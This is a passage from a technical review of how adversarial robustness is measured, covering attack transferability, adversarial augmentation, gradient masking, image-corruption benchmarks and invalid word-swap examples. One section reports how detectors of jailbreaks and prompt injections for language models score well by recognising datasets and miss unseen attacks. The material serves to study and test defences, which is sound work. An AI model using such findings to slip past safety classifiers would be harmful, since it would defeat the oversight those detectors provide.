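Other experiments also found that adversarial examples often fail against a second model. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), TextFooler examples made against one classifier of Amazon reviews fooled another, trained on the same data, 41% of the time. TextBugger examples on Twitter data transferred 29% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that an attack allowed to change ten bytes of a file succeeded 90% of the time when it had access to the detector itself,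 but 35% of the time against a copy trained from a different seed.

With images, a stronger attack transferred less well between models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared attacks on two copies of the Inception v3 image classifier that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training images. The strongest attack fooled the copy it was aimed at more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of the successful images also fooled the other copy. For a much weaker attack, 56% of the successful images did. Kurakin et al. suggest that a long search may overfit to one network's parameters. If so, a fixed test set made with a better search could be easier for every model except the one it was made against.

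Researchers can make a fixed set less specific to one model by attacking several models at once. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a genetic algorithm to choose a group of models, and examples made against the group fooled almost all existing text classifiers. In the malware study, too, an attacker who trained more substitute detectors came close to the success rate of a direct attack. Reusing a fixed set also takes little work, and people need to check its labels only once. Developers who train large language models on jailbreaks can likewise generate the prompts once or during training.

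### Augmentation under a regenerated attack

Si and colleagues report that models trained with ADA did well on the fixed examples and poorly when the attack was rerun. They give no figures for ADA on the fixed examples, but any such score would be hard to interpret without a retrained, undefended model for comparison. Comparing ADA with the original BERT instead would count the 40 to 73 points that come from a new seed as part of the defence's effect.

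They do give figures for the regenerated attacks. They tested four undefended copies of each model, which shows how much accuracy varies when only the seed changes.

| Model and data | Attack | Four undefended models | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.8–20.3 | 27.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.0–5.7 | 9.0 |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 23.4–30.1 | 25.8 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.6–3.5 | 3.1 |
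| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 25.5–32.1 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.3–9.3 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 16.0–28.1 | 24.8 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.8–6.4 | 12.5 |

ADA's accuracy is clearly above the undefended range in only three of the eight rows, although its training examples came from the test attack. On AG News, ADA raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 47.5% to 67.0% under PWWS and from 25.5% to 44.6% under TextFooler, so Si and colleagues' conclusion that conventional ADA is "actually ineffective" under a regenerated attack is too strong. Even where accuracy hardly changed, the attack sometimes had to change more words. PWWS had to change 35% of the words in IMDB reviews to fool BERT after ADA, compared with 24% before.

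Si and colleagues also tested mixup, which blends pairs of training examples inside the network without running an attack. On IMDB, mixup raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 28.1% to 44.1% under PWWS and from 6.4% to 21.1% under TextFooler, both much higher than with ADA. On AG News it made almost no difference. Similarly, in the 2021 benchmark, perturbation-based training did better than ADA on the long reviews but mostly worse on the short news items.

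Si and colleagues report a result that conflicts with Ivgi and Berant's finding that online augmentation beats offline. When they combined ADA with mixup and generated new adversarial examples at every epoch, RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS on SST-2 fell from 36.7% to 28.5%. They think the half-trained model is easy to attack in the first epochs, so training on the resulting examples helps little. Ivgi and Berant attacked the model at every step and still saw gains, so the schedule and the amount of adversarial data probably matter as well.

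A fixed test set can give ADA a second advantage besides the seen-attack advantage. If the test examples and ADA's training examples both come from attacks on the same original model, they share both the word list and that model's particular mistakes. A model trained on embedding perturbations has seen neither the word list nor those mistakes. Rerunning the attack removes the second advantage but not the first, because the word list stays the same. Si and colleagues tested no perturbation-based defence, so the size of the second advantage is unknown.

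### When the rerun attack is the easier test

In the text experiments, the regenerated attack was always the harder test. Image studies from 2016 to 2018 show that it can also be the easier test if training has spoiled the information the attack relies on. Those studies used perturbation-based training, which on images can include the test attack itself and so can also have a seen-attack advantage.

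Many of these experiments used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image $X$ with correct label $y$ in a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X L(X, y)\right)$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images altered this way and tested it with the same attack. The attack made the images easier for the model to classify, raising its accuracy from 76.6% on unaltered images to 88.7% on images altered with $\epsilon$ = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

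They called this label leaking. FGSM's formula contains the correct label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label, and its one simple step produces patterns regular enough for a network to learn. The trained model could then infer the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model classifies the altered image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but not when it doesn't. In their tests, the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the label or took many steps.

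*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because altered images were easier to classify even when the attack did not use the true label. It argues instead that training on one-step examples changed the model so that a small step along the gradient could slightly reduce the loss rather than increase it. On either account, the high score comes from adaptation to one procedure and is weak evidence of how the model would perform against other attacks.

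Training on an attack that doesn't use the true label didn't make the robustness general. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the model considers least likely. With $\epsilon$ = 2, the trained model classified 73.5% of the attacked images correctly and an undefended model 30.8%. Repeating the step several times within the same limit lowered the trained model's accuracy to 29.1% and the undefended model's to 23.3%. The trained model's lead shrank from 43 points to 6, so its seen-attack advantage over an undefended model was about 37 points, although the two attacks differ only in the number of steps.

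Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why single-step training can fail in this way. The training objective rewards a low loss on whatever images the one-step attack finds. A model $h$ can achieve that by becoming robust, or by making the attack find poor examples:

$$L\left(h(X^{adv}), y\right) \ll \max_{\|X'-X\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\left(h(X'), y\right)$$

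The left side is the loss at the image that one step reaches, and the right side is the highest loss anywhere within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues found that the trained model's loss curved sharply around each image, so the gradient at the image pointed in a nearly useless direction, an effect called gradient masking.

The evidence comes from tests on the least-likely-class model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The model misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradients, but 36.3% when the images came from an attack on a different, undefended model. Adding a small random step before the gradient step, to escape the distorted region, raised the error to 64.8%. Training had also weakened the attack itself, since images made against the trained model were less effective against undefended models.

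To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training images by attacking other models, whose gradients the model in training can't affect. The table compares top-choice error rates in per cent. For transferred attacks, it gives the highest error rate among attacks generated on models that took no part in training.

| Training of Inception v3 | Unaltered images | One-step attack, rerun | Transferred attacks |
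|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| On attacks against itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Also on attacks against three other models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

The model trained only on attacks against itself wins by 16.7 points when the attack is rerun but loses by 7.4 when the examples come from elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise testing every defence both ways. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) later found that adding terms to the training objective can reduce the masking and let single-step training match the slower multi-step kind, so the problem is not inherent in taking one step.

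*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows how the two tests complement each other. Its defence, which uses a one-step search in training, raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 12.2% to 30.7% under FGSM. Masking could explain that gain. But accuracy also rose from 5.9% to 14.4% on DamageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images, where masking can't help because the images don't depend on the model's gradients. Retraining may account for some of the second gain, as it did with BERT.

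For text, gradient masking is a risk mainly with attacks that use gradients, such as A2T, and not with TextFooler. Masking may be why PGD-AT did so much better under A2T than under other attacks. FAT, the single-step text defence, shows no sign of masking. Masking should have made its lead over Flooding-X larger under the gradient-based attack GBDA than under TextFooler, but the lead was smaller.

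### Training images that resemble the test

A model can also be trained on images similar to the test images when no attack is involved. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to test images at five levels of severity. The usual rule is to keep these kinds of damage out of the training images.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) applied this rule with some care in *AugMix*, which alters each training image with several chains of simple operations, such as rotation, and overlays the results. They dropped the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and patch-removal operations because these overlapped with the benchmark, and they used no noise or blur. They also removed the overlapping operations from a rival method, AutoAugment. Another rival method adds patches of Gaussian noise, which is in the benchmark, so they replaced that noise with uniform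 noise.

The last substitution shows the weakness of the rule. Uniform noise follows a different formula from Gaussian noise, but the resulting images look much alike. Mintun and colleagues, who had found that overlaid copies of an image prepare a model for motion blur, proposed a way to measure such resemblance. They describe each kind of alteration by its average effect $f$ on the features that a neural network extracts from an image. The distance between a training method and a kind of damage is then

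$$d = \min_{a} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\|$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of the alterations used in training, and the second term is the average for that kind of damage. The formula takes the closest training alteration rather than the average one, because a few similar images in training can be enough. Mintun and colleagues trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 kinds of damage, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6.

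On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Patch Gaussian had a lower error than AutoAugment on the standard set (17.0% versus 19.4%) but a higher error on the dissimilar set (23.8% versus 21.0%). AugMix had a lower error than both on each set, but its gain over ordinary training fell from 15.9 percentage points on the standard set to 11.1 on the dissimilar set, about 70% of the original gain.

Even the results on the dissimilar benchmark are uncertain, because it has only ten kinds of damage. If Mintun and colleagues had left out two of them on ImageNet, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. They recommend treating kinds of damage like any other data, setting some aside for tuning and a dissimilar group for the final test.

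Leaving a kind of damage out of the augmentations no longer guarantees that it will be new to the model, because current image models learn from billions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images. Scores on ImageNet-C had also levelled off, so they designed six artificial distortions that seldom occur online, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that breaks it into bent vertical lines.

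To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they fine-tuned a large model on other images with exactly the same distortions. This also measures how much knowledge of the test is worth:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
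| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

The average gain was about 30 points, while accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on these distortions except for analysis. Some recent progress does seem general, since the best models matched or beat people on the new distortions without training on them.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

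Classifiers that detect attacks on language models have a similar problem with the datasets their examples come from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, which include jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

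The usual test is cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test data. Fomin compared this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. The measure is AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

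The detector using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This means it ranked about 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Official test splits didn't solve the problem, because they come from the same source as the training data. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on the six datasets with official test splits. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

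| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can label their examples correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from. Enron consists of harmless company emails. A detector can learn to treat any text laid out like an Enron email as safe, which gives the right label for every Enron email in the test but doesn't help it catch an attack sent by email. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, and Fomin put the same instructions about a secret password before every one, so a detector can label all of Mosscap correctly by recognising those instructions.

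It is easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable parts, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Datasets that contain only one class don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

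To look for the features responsible, Fomin checked how much weight the detector gave each feature after one dataset was removed from training. Of the 50 most important features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was missing. But deleting all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar attacks, since leaving out a dataset removes both its style and its attack techniques.

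Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Several of them gave more weight to small datasets or rare categories. This can't remove a shortcut that works on every dataset in training, since Enron emails are harmless however much they count. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises a model for revealing which dataset a prompt came from, gained 0.4 points with very uneven effects. (Its adversary is a classifier that guesses the dataset, so it has nothing to do with attacks on the input.)

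The most informative remedy was to remove the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections sent by email, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one damages the other. This makes sense for InjecAgent, where the command inside a tool's output is the attack itself and also identifies the dataset.

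Other recent work on attack detectors has also found that results on one dataset may not carry over to another. An early version of the detector in *GuardNet* (2026) did well on data from its training sources, but its F1 score fell to 0.46 on a dataset it hadn't seen. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the alarm threshold of three released detectors on one dataset and kept it for the other datasets. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

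Examples from a single attack can also carry such a signature. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that a released set of jailbreak prompts repeated one underlying request and varied mainly in the string of characters appended to it, so a detector could score well by recognising the request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the added strings, to tell whether the detector responded to the request or the string.

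Fomin didn't compare ADA with perturbation-based training, but a random split would probably favour ADA. If researchers divide one collection of adversarial prompts between training and test, a model trained with ADA learns the collection's style and subject matter along with the attack. A model given perturbation-based training on only ordinary prompts doesn't learn that style or subject matter.

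Leaving out one dataset doesn't guarantee an independent test either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Detectors identified 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out.

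## Added examples that change the meaning

Adversarial data augmentation keeps the original labels, so an attack that changes a text's meaning can add a wrongly labelled example to the training set. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. Augmentation would add the result, "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study", as a positive review. They also found the reverse error, a negative review in which "sensible" replaced "unwise".

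### How such swaps pass the filters

TextFooler's part-of-speech check can't catch these errors, because a word and its opposite are usually the same part of speech. Only the two similarity checks could catch them.

The first compares word vectors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well this comparison separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review. Counter-fitting pushes apart only the pairs that a dictionary lists as opposites. "Unconvincing" is the opposite of "convincing", so counter-fitting probably never pushed it away from "compelling".

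The second check turns a passage of about 15 words into a vector before and after the swap, and requires the two vectors to have a similarity of at least 0.878. Chiang and Lee found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even after they replaced ten words with random common ones, it stayed at roughly 0.8. The similarity seems to depend mostly on how many words the two passages share.

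The check was also weaker in practice than its threshold suggests. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) noticed in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler compared each new version with the previous one, so small permitted changes could add up. (Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original, so implementations may differ.) When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, the attack success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

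### Meaning and label

Hauser and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge individual swaps made by four attacks. For each attack, they showed 100 swaps, each within an 11-word fragment, and asked five workers whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the table below, the meaning counts as preserved if the average rating is above 5 ("somewhat agree").

An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them preserve the meaning. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks with $i$ swaps and $q$ the share of swaps that preserve the meaning, they estimate the valid share as

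$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and an attack with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. They conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid across the four attack methods.

The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate, if anything, overstates how many examples are valid, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. It could also understate the number, because good swaps may cluster in texts with good synonyms. If each text's swaps were either all good or all bad, about 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid.

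A more important problem for augmentation is that a text can lose its exact meaning and keep its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested labels directly. They showed 378 people a mixture of original and altered reviews, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and the original's label to 71.9% of the altered texts, with large differences between attacks:

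| Attack | Swaps that preserve the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews that people gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks the same way, but TextFooler's labels mostly stayed correct. Its 2.9-point gap from the originals isn't statistically significant, although with about 210 judgments per attack the true gap could be as large as 8 points. For BAE, people did little better than guessing. About 43% of its labels are wrong if its invalid texts read clearly as the opposite class, but if readers can only guess at the class of those texts, about 86% of its texts have no clear label.

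Chiang and Lee checked word swaps with WordNet instead of human judges. Of 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News items, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense of the word and 75.4% used a synonym for another sense. This test is strict and relies on software to guess each word's sense. It again measures changes in meaning, not in labels. One successful attack changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" in an item about a Ukrainian presidential candidate. The new wording is odd, but the item is still world news. Bad swaps probably change topic labels less often than sentiment labels, which can depend on one adjective.

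### Attack success under stricter filters

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, rebuilt the TextFooler attack with a grammar checker and with similarity thresholds chosen from human ratings, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word threshold mattered most. On Yelp, removing it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9% and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

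Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also reject many swaps that their raters accepted. But even with looser thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, TextFooler succeeded only 7.5% of the time on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp. So most of TextFooler's apparent success depends on swaps that reasonable filters would remove.

Even the strict version makes odd texts. Chiang and Lee found that it often just changes a word's form, such as "Vote" to "Voted", because high similarity thresholds favour forms of the same word. The grammar checker misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per news item into the wrong form, the checker reported about one error per item. Such texts are ungrammatical, but their labels are probably right.

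Stricter filters also leave much less data for augmentation. From 9,595 film-review sentences, Morris and colleagues obtained 7,382 adversarial examples with the original TextFooler and 825 with a stricter version. Adding the larger set to the training data slightly lowered BERT's clean accuracy, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. Neither set changed robustness significantly, which contradicts the gain Jin and colleagues reported for augmentation with TextFooler. Because the sets differ in size as well as quality, it would have been better to compare the strict set with a random 825 examples from the original TextFooler.

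### Random swaps against real attacks

Hauser and colleagues also tried a form of augmentation that takes little compute and never checks whether a swap fools the model. For each training text, it uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most and replaces them with random neighbours from TextFooler's word vectors, favouring the less similar ones. They compared this with offline augmentation using TextFooler and with online augmentation.

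| Training | AG News: TextFooler's success | Hours | Yelp: TextFooler's success | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Random swaps | 52.4% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| Offline augmentation | 56.2% | 45.2 | 95.1% | 56.9 |
| Online augmentation | 34.5% | 160.3 | 59.5% | 107.9 |

On Yelp, random swaps beat both by a wide margin. But Hauser and colleagues stopped online augmentation after 5 epochs, before it had converged, because it took too much compute, while random swaps had 12 epochs. On AG News, where each had 12 epochs, online augmentation beat random swaps by 18 points. The Yelp result is therefore good evidence about how much compute the methods need, but not about which is better when fully trained.

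Random swaps also use the attacker's word source, so they succeed while using knowledge of the attack. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words changed this way may not be a valid input. Training on such texts still cut TextFooler's success by 33 points on AG News and 61 on Yelp. Part of the gain may be legitimate, because TextFooler tends to insert rare words and random swaps make a model more familiar with them. On AG News, the words TextFooler inserted appeared a median of 18 times in the training data, against 736 for the words they replaced. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to keep an answer after the evidence for it has been removed.

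### How label errors affect the comparison

Suppose a benchmark uses one altered version of each review, and in a share $m$ of them the alteration has reversed the true label. Let $r$ be a model's accuracy on the valid texts and $s$ the share of the mislabelled ones on which it gives the old, now wrong, answer. The benchmark counts those wrong answers as correct, so its score is

$$R = (1-m)\,r + m\,s$$

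and augmentation's lead over perturbation-based training is

$$R_A - R_P = (1-m)(r_A - r_P) + m(s_A - s_P)$$

In a constructed example with 100 reviews, 20 have reversed labels:

| | Augmentation | Perturbation-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 valid reviews | 50 | 54 |
| Gives the old answer on the 20 reversed reviews | 15 | 2 |
| Benchmark score | 65% | 56% |
| Accuracy on valid reviews | 62.5% | 67.5% |

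Augmentation scores 9 points higher on the benchmark but 5 points lower on valid reviews. The model trained with perturbations hasn't learned the attack's mistakes, so it is marked wrong whenever it correctly treats "unconvincing" as negative. Testing with a held-out attack that uses the same word list doesn't remove the bias toward augmentation, because that attack makes many of the same bad swaps.

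The bias can't exceed $m$. By the calculation used for BAE above, TextFooler's labels are wrong or unclear for roughly 4% to 7% of sentiment texts, which is too few to explain a lead of 20 points. BAE's rate is high enough to determine which method ranks higher. However, these rates come from attacks on undefended models. When an attack generates new examples against a robust model, valid swaps fail more often and the search continues, so a larger share of its successes may be invalid.

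In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether models trained on word substitutions miss changes in meaning. They replaced one word with its antonym, for example "difference" with "sameness" in one of two matching questions, and counted the attack as successful if the model wrongly kept its answer. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, SAFER's random substitutions cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6%, but raised the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the antonym success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

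Augmentation with A2T did not cause this harm in BERT. It reduced synonym success to 21.7% and left antonym success at 56.5%. The word lists may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues took SAFER's substitutes from plain GloVe vectors, which often place opposites close together, while A2T uses counter-fitted vectors and strict filters. If so, the harm comes more from bad substitutes than from augmentation itself. Chen and colleagues tested no perturbation-based method, so they don't show whether such training avoids the harm.

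### Perturbations that change an image's class

Large numerical perturbations can also change the true class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence, named the original class.

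By that rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rises to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full benchmark, close to where their scaling laws predict that robustness stops improving. This figure is rough because it relies on three raters from one team, but the raters averaged 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack caused most of their errors.

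Training images can have the same fault. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after the training attack, though they don't count such cases. The training and test attacks here have the same pixel limit, so perturbation-based training can benefit in the same way as augmentation does in text. In text, FreeLB with a very loose norm limit might also change "compelling" enough to erase its difference from "unconvincing", but it wouldn't be especially likely to repeat TextFooler's mistakes.

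### Checking the labels by hand

An audit for text needs four groups of examples: the examples that augmentation added to the training set, the successful test attacks on each of the two defended models, and unaltered originals. The originals are essential because people disagreed with the given label on 11% of the original texts in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Each rater should see only one version of a text and choose a label or "can't tell". Morris and colleagues point out that asking whether two texts are similar doesn't work, because people may call texts similar when they differ by only a few words.

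The number of texts depends on how small an effect the audit has to find. These figures assume 95% confidence, an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, and 89% agreement on the originals:

| Aim | Texts per group |
|---|---|
| Estimate any error rate to within 5 points | 385 |
| Detect a 10-point drop in agreement | 210 |
| Detect a 5-point drop in agreement | 740 |

Ivgi and Berant checked their own attack space on 50 to 100 texts per dataset, with two annotators each. That sample is large enough to rule out gross errors, but too small to distinguish the 5.5-point drop they saw on BoolQ from chance. A reasonable default is 400 texts per group with three raters each, or 4,800 labels in all. At the 10 cents per item that Hauser and colleagues paid for short fragments, this would cost about $480, and more for long reviews.

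Removing the invalid successes, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, corrects only half of the bias. A model is no longer penalised for rightly changing its answer, but it still gets credit for wrongly keeping it, because that error never appears among the successful attacks. Auditors therefore also need about 400 texts in which raters agree that a small edit reversed the label. Running both models on these texts gives $s$ directly. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built with 14 attacks, used crowd workers to check that its examples were valid, so it doesn't supply this second set.

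Perturbation-based training on text produces no altered sentences to label, so auditors can instead count how many of the word pairs that reversed a label lie within the norm limit used in training. With images, they can label the perturbed training examples themselves, and labeling 400 would show whether cases like Bartoldson and colleagues' horse are rare or common.

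## Valid and invalid training examples in text, network traffic and malware

Perturbation-based training rarely produces inputs that could exist. In malware detection, for example, it produces lists of program features that no working program has. Attacks that produce only valid examples are slow to run and take expert work to build. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether developers can avoid that time and work by training on invalid examples instead. Invalid examples gave partial protection in text classification, full protection in the detection of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers) and almost none in malware detection. In all three domains, though, the valid attack used in training was also a test attack.

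### Equal numbers of examples

For each domain, Dyrmishi and colleagues picked a valid attack to defend against and one or more invalid attacks to train on. They trained a separate model with each attack and tested all the models with the valid attack. Each model was trained on the same number of adversarial examples, so none could do better just because it had more data.

Generating the same number of examples takes much longer with some attacks than with others. AIMED, the valid malware attack, took 45.3 seconds per example and projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.002 seconds, so 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore also gave the invalid attacks up to four times as many examples in text and malware.

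Even with equal numbers, the models are trained with different information about the test attack. A model trained on the attack itself is at the fourth information level, while most of the others were trained with no information about it or with only some of its constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues assume that a real defender either doesn't have the valid attack or lacks the resources to run it. They use the model trained on it as a reference point for how much protection is attainable. The comparison is unfair only if a reader treats the results as a ranking of training methods.

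They also checked how valid each attack's output was:

| Domain | Attack | What it changes | Check | Examples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | TextFooler | Words | Spelling correction | 92.7% |
| Text | DeepWordBug | Characters | Spelling correction | 12.6% |
| Traffic | FENCE | Traffic features, within domain rules | Domain rules | 100% |
| Traffic | PGD | Traffic features, freely | Domain rules | 0% |
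| Malware | AIMED | The program file itself | Domain rules, then a test run | 100% |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | Program features, within domain rules | Domain rules | 100% |
| Malware | U-MoEvA2 | Program features, freely | Domain rules | 2% |
| Malware | PGD | Program features, freely | Domain rules | 0% |

The domain rules describe how features depend on each other. In traffic, for example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. An example that breaks a rule can't exist, but following every rule doesn't make an example possible. MoEvA2's examples pass the malware rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues count them as invalid because there is no guarantee that anyone could build a program with those features. Only AIMED changes real files, and it runs each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it still works.

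The text check is the weakest because correct spelling doesn't guarantee a correct label. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which is no longer clearly a complaint. DeepWordBug changes it to "pKorly executed comedy", which readers can still recognise as a complaint. If a valid example is a readable text that keeps its label, the typo is arguably more valid than the word substitution.

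### Word swaps against typos

The text experiment compares two forms of augmentation, but no embedding perturbations. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, on tweets labelled offensive or not, and on AG News. Each model trained normally for one epoch, then for four epochs on adversarial examples alone, with one adversarial example per training text in each epoch. The table gives the percentage of attacked texts on which the attack failed.

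| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug training | TextFooler training | TextFooler training's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler (seen) | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 8.38 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS (held out) | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 | 7.94 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler (seen) | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 | 24.01 |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS (held out) | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 | 16.94 |
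| AG News | TextFooler (seen) | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 | 8.85 |
| AG News | PWWS (held out) | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 | 5.85 |

TextFooler training's lead on the seen attack exceeds its held-out lead by 0.44 points on Rotten Tomatoes, 7.07 on Tweet Offensive and 3.00 on AG News. With roughly 900 to 1,000 attacked texts per score, the standard error of each difference is up to about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. Only the Tweet Offensive difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

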